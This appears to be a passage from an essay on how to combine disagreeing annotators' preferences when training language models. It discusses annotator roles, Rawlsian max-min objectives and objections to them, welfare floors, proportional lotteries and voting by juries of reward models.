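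When annotators speak for themselves, averaging has no errors to cancel, and a 60–40 split between the secular and spiritual replies doesn't determine which one the model should give. Following the majority, maximising the average and protecting the minority are all possible, and each needs a moral defence. Coyne argues that aggregation under the authority role becomes a question of fairness and legitimacy, and accepts that this may call for weighting by group.

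Coyne discusses how to combine labels rather than which reward to maximise, but the roles also apply fairly directly to objectives. The examples in the table are Coyne's.

| Role | Example | What disagreement means | Objective it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Some annotators misjudged what the designers want | Pooled |
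| Evidence about an independent fact | Is this medication dose correct? | Some annotators are wrong | Pooled, with more weight for reliable annotators |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive song lyrics? | The community is divided, and the split is itself the fact to estimate | Pooled, from a representative sample |
| Authority | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline? | People want different things | None without a further moral argument |

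Coyne classifies group-robust preference optimization under authority because Ramesh and colleagues defend it as a way to treat groups equitably. But the survey experiment by Ramesh and colleagues fits the evidence role better. The model had to predict what people in a named country think, so a high loss meant it had predicted that country's opinions badly. Nobody in one country was harmed when the model predicted another country's opinions correctly.

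A recorded choice doesn't show which role the annotator had in mind. Someone comparing the two replies to the grieving user might be guessing what the company wants, estimating what would comfort most bereaved people, or saying how they think a chatbot should speak about faith. Coyne suspects that vague instructions partly explain why annotators often disagree, and recommends a separate training pipeline for each kind of question.

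Annotators' authority also depends on conditions that few annotator pools meet. Coyne argues that annotators need to be a random or representative sample of the population, and that the developer must agree to be bound by their decisions. A company that screens annotators for agreement and then presents their verdict as the public's would appear to have passed on responsibility that it still holds. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov are more pessimistic. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), they argue that where reasonable people disagree about morality, RLHF provides neither enough evidence that an answer is right nor enough political legitimacy to impose it.

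### The case for max-min

1. One policy must serve everyone.
2. Groups have different things at stake in what it does.
3. The worst-off group has priority.
4. So developers should choose the policy that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible.

The philosophical case for protecting the worst-off group draws on John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. He argued that they would allow inequalities in goods such as income and wealth only where these most benefit the least advantaged, a rule known as the difference principle. Gabriel (2022) applies this rule to AI in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*. Gabriel argues that when an AI system becomes part of a major institution, it must do as much for the worst-off as any alternative design could, rather than just leave them better off than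 before.

Premise 1 is often false. A chatbot can answer groups differently, and it can show several replies at once. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes a rule for choosing a list of replies that entitles larger groups with a shared preference to more places. In a list of five, the 40 people in a hundred who prefer the spiritual reply could claim two places. The premise is more plausible when the same output applies to many people, as when a model moderates a forum or helps decide who receives a donated kidney.

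Premise 2 is true for some prompts but doubtful for others. Respondents from the five countries in Zhang and colleagues' survey showed similar distributions of values when choosing everyday replies, so protecting the worst-off country would achieve little for such replies. Comparisons also measure how much a group has at stake only relative to the noise in its members' choices.

Premise 3 has a narrower scope in Rawls's theory than in max-min training. Gabriel applies the difference principle most confidently to systems that affect access to credit, welfare or work, and finds the case for extending it to other AI systems inconclusive. For Rawls, the worst-off are people who lack income, wealth or the social conditions for self-respect, but the group with the lowest fitted reward might be wealthy people who dislike the model's tone. A developer who wanted to follow Rawls would need to know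 how replies affect people's lives, which preference data don't measure.

### Objections to max-min, and the replies

**A tiny group can determine the outcome.** Suppose the 60/40 case becomes 99 people who prefer reply A by 2 units and one who prefers reply B by 4, with each person's less-liked reply at zero. The max-min policy still gives A only two thirds of the time. Compared with always giving A, the 99 people lose 66 units in total and the one person gains 1.33. A defender can reply that priority for the worst-off is meant to ignore group size, since a rule that favored any large enough majority would protect nobody.

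The reply works better for some preferences than for others. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that preferences are evidence about what an AI should do but not the final standard, because they can be prejudiced or uninformed. If the one person wants the model to insult a religious minority, their low reward does not justify more insults. Pooling counts that preference too, but limits its influence to 1 percent of the comparisons. Max-min has no such limit, so it depends more on someone deciding which preferences deserve protection.

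Max-min lowers the average reward in the same example from 1.98 to 1.33. Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about this kind of trade-off, although both imagined people choosing rules for society without favouring their own position. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the hundred people would have a 99 percent chance of 2 units if the model always gave A, compared with a certain 1.33 under max-min. Since these units are already utilities, Harsanyi's reasoning favours always giving A. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) reports that the philosopher Robert Nozick also criticised Rawls's theory as too averse to risk. The paper bases the worst-case rule on uncertainty and offers less cautious versions of Rawls's argument.

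That defence is weaker for a developer who knows roughly how large each group is than for one who doesn't know which groups the system will affect. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) recounts a doubt that applies to both thinkers, about how anyone could know that all free and rational people would accept either rule.

Max-min can also rank two policies equally when one is better for some groups and worse for none. For example, it doesn't distinguish a policy that gives two groups rewards of 1 and 2 from one that gives them 1 and 5. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) reports that in a 2021 competition between search systems, 83 percent of the entries tied when judged by their worst case. Leximin avoids this problem by breaking ties on the next-lowest reward, without reducing the reward of the worst-off group.

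Protecting the worst-off group can fail to protect the worst-off person. Suppose nine members of one group have a reward of 5 and the tenth has 0, while everyone in a second group has 4. The first group averages 4.5, so max-min training helps the second group and does nothing for the person at 0. Some injustices follow group lines, however. Gabriel cites the concern that parole algorithms compound past racial injustice, which could easily be missed in a list of individual scores. This justifies protecting particular groups with a history of bad treatment, but it gives no reason to protect clusters that an algorithm found in people's taste for long answers.

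The outcome depends on who draws the groups. Grouping the same annotators by age instead of by country reduced how often the policy chose response A from 100 to 28 percent. Wojtowicz and colleagues concede that such weights and guarantees concentrate power in whoever sets them, but add that pooled training already sets weights implicitly through the choice of annotators. Choosing groups is still somewhat different from choosing annotators, because a developer can check a pool of annotators against a census but can't use a census to decide which grouping is right. Gabriel argued in a talk at the University of Oxford that alignment must be justifiable to the people it affects, and that the principles should come from a fair process. Applying this to grouping would give the people affected a say in how the groups are drawn before anyone knew which policy would result.

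Halpern and colleagues point out that applying an egalitarian rule requires information about how a response's value varies between annotators. Suppose one response is worth 2 to everybody, while another is worth 3 to half the annotators and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but an egalitarian rule ranks the first higher. One comparison per annotator can't reveal this difference, just as it can't reveal hidden groups, but two linked comparisons per annotator are enough under mild conditions. The time an annotator takes to answer may also help show how strongly they feel.

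### Positions in between

Several proposals protect minorities without giving all priority to the lowest reward. The simplest is a trade-off parameter that shifts the objective between average and minimum reward, such as the one Park and colleagues describe. The developer must still choose its setting. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, instead build a small portfolio of policies, so that for each setting in a wide range, at least one policy is close to the best. Decision-makers can then compare what the policies do before choosing a definition of welfare.

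Wojtowicz and colleagues keep average welfare as the objective but add a floor below which no person's or group's welfare may fall. They measure welfare relative to a model that picks between two replies at random. In the example with 99 people and one, a floor at zero forces the policy to give each reply half the time, since any other split leaves someone worse off than random choice. A looser floor might let each person fall below random choice by up to 80 percent of the most they could have gained over it. The policy then gives A 90 percent of the time, and the average reward is 1.79, compared with 1.98 without a floor and 1.33 under max-min.

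Setting a floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people it protects. In this example, the one person's weight must rise from 0.01 to 0.495 before A and B have the same weighted average. The height of the floor then determines how often the policy gives B. The max-min objective is the same method with the floor set as high as possible for everyone at once.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested individual floors on the preferences they had estimated for Community Alignment's annotators. Average welfare fell as the floor rose, and a small number of people accounted for the loss. This partly confirms the worry about tiny groups, but a slightly lower floor could protect nearly everyone with a much smaller loss. The study's 15 response features may also describe some of these people's preferences badly.

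Proportionality avoids comparing rewards. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, group people by their favourite response, so nobody has to choose a partition. They want each response's probability to be at least $\alpha$ times the share of people who rank it first, and at $\alpha=1$ the probabilities equal the shares. Their motivating case is a near tie between two responses, A and B. If 50.1 percent of people prefer A, standard training without a KL penalty produces a policy that always gives A, but if a few people change their minds, it produces one that always gives B. A proportional policy barely changes. Proportionality also limits what a group can gain by lying about its preferences, since under exact proportionality a fifth of the population can never push the probability of its favourite response above 20 percent.

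Their method estimates these shares from anonymous comparisons. A response's share of first places can't exceed its lowest win rate against any rival, because everyone who ranks it first prefers it to each of them. In the earlier example with secular, spiritual and scripture replies, the lowest win rates are 60, 40 and 0 percent. These add up to 100 percent, as the shares must, so they are the exact shares. In most cases the lowest win rates add up to more than 100 percent, and a range of possible shares fits the data.

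Proportionality can leave every group worse off when a good compromise exists. In the earlier example of two opposed halves with a compromise worth 0.8 to each, nobody ranks the compromise first, so an exactly proportional policy never gives it and each group averages 0.5 instead of 0.8. Kim and colleagues include a parameter that moves the policy from proportionality towards a response that beats every other head to head, if there is one. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that proportional lotteries over people can lose almost all achievable welfare in the worst case, when a small group cares intensely and nearly everyone else leans slightly the other way. They found no such pattern in their four datasets.

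*Policy Aggregation* (2024) applies voting rules to people's rankings of whole policies. Rankings don't require a zero point or a common scale, but they also don't show how strongly people prefer one policy to another.

### A jury of reward models

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, May 2026) proposes combining people's preferences when the model answers a prompt, rather than during training. The method first learns a few shared reward functions and describes each annotator by a set of weights on them, which makes a personal reward model easy to fit. When a user sends a prompt, the language model writes several candidate replies. A jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees. As values change, the developer fits weights for new annotators and adds their reward models to the jury pool.

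Freedman argues that aggregation should be explicit, so that people can audit and dispute it. With a jury, an auditor can look up how each juror ranked the candidates and recount the votes under another rule. A pooled reward model combines the same disagreements into a single score, which makes them hard to separate again.

The experiments used simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose values Freedman specified by hand along six moral dimensions. Juries of 30 voted on three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. When the jurors came evenly from all three centuries, the rules agreed on only one of the three questions.

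On the other two questions, plurality voting and instant-runoff voting most often chose the reply that 16th-century juries preferred. The Borda count and Copeland's method, which counts head-to-head wins, chose the reply that 20th-century juries preferred. The 16th-century jurors agreed with each other much more in their rankings than the other jurors did, so they probably acted as a bloc under rules that depend on first choices. Three questions with invented jurors can't show how often this would happen with real people, but they show that the outcome can depend heavily on the voting rule even when the jury looks fair.

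Using a jury doesn't settle the argument between equal weight and group protection either, because someone has to allocate the seats. Freedman drew jurors at random with equal numbers from each century, and suggests that a later version could guarantee seats to every sufficiently large group. If a jury of 30 voted on the two replies to the grieving user, seats in proportion to the number of annotators would give the larger group 24 and the smaller group 6. The secular reply would then win by 18 votes to 12 on average. If each group had 15 seats, the spiritual reply would win by 16.5 to 13.5 on average.
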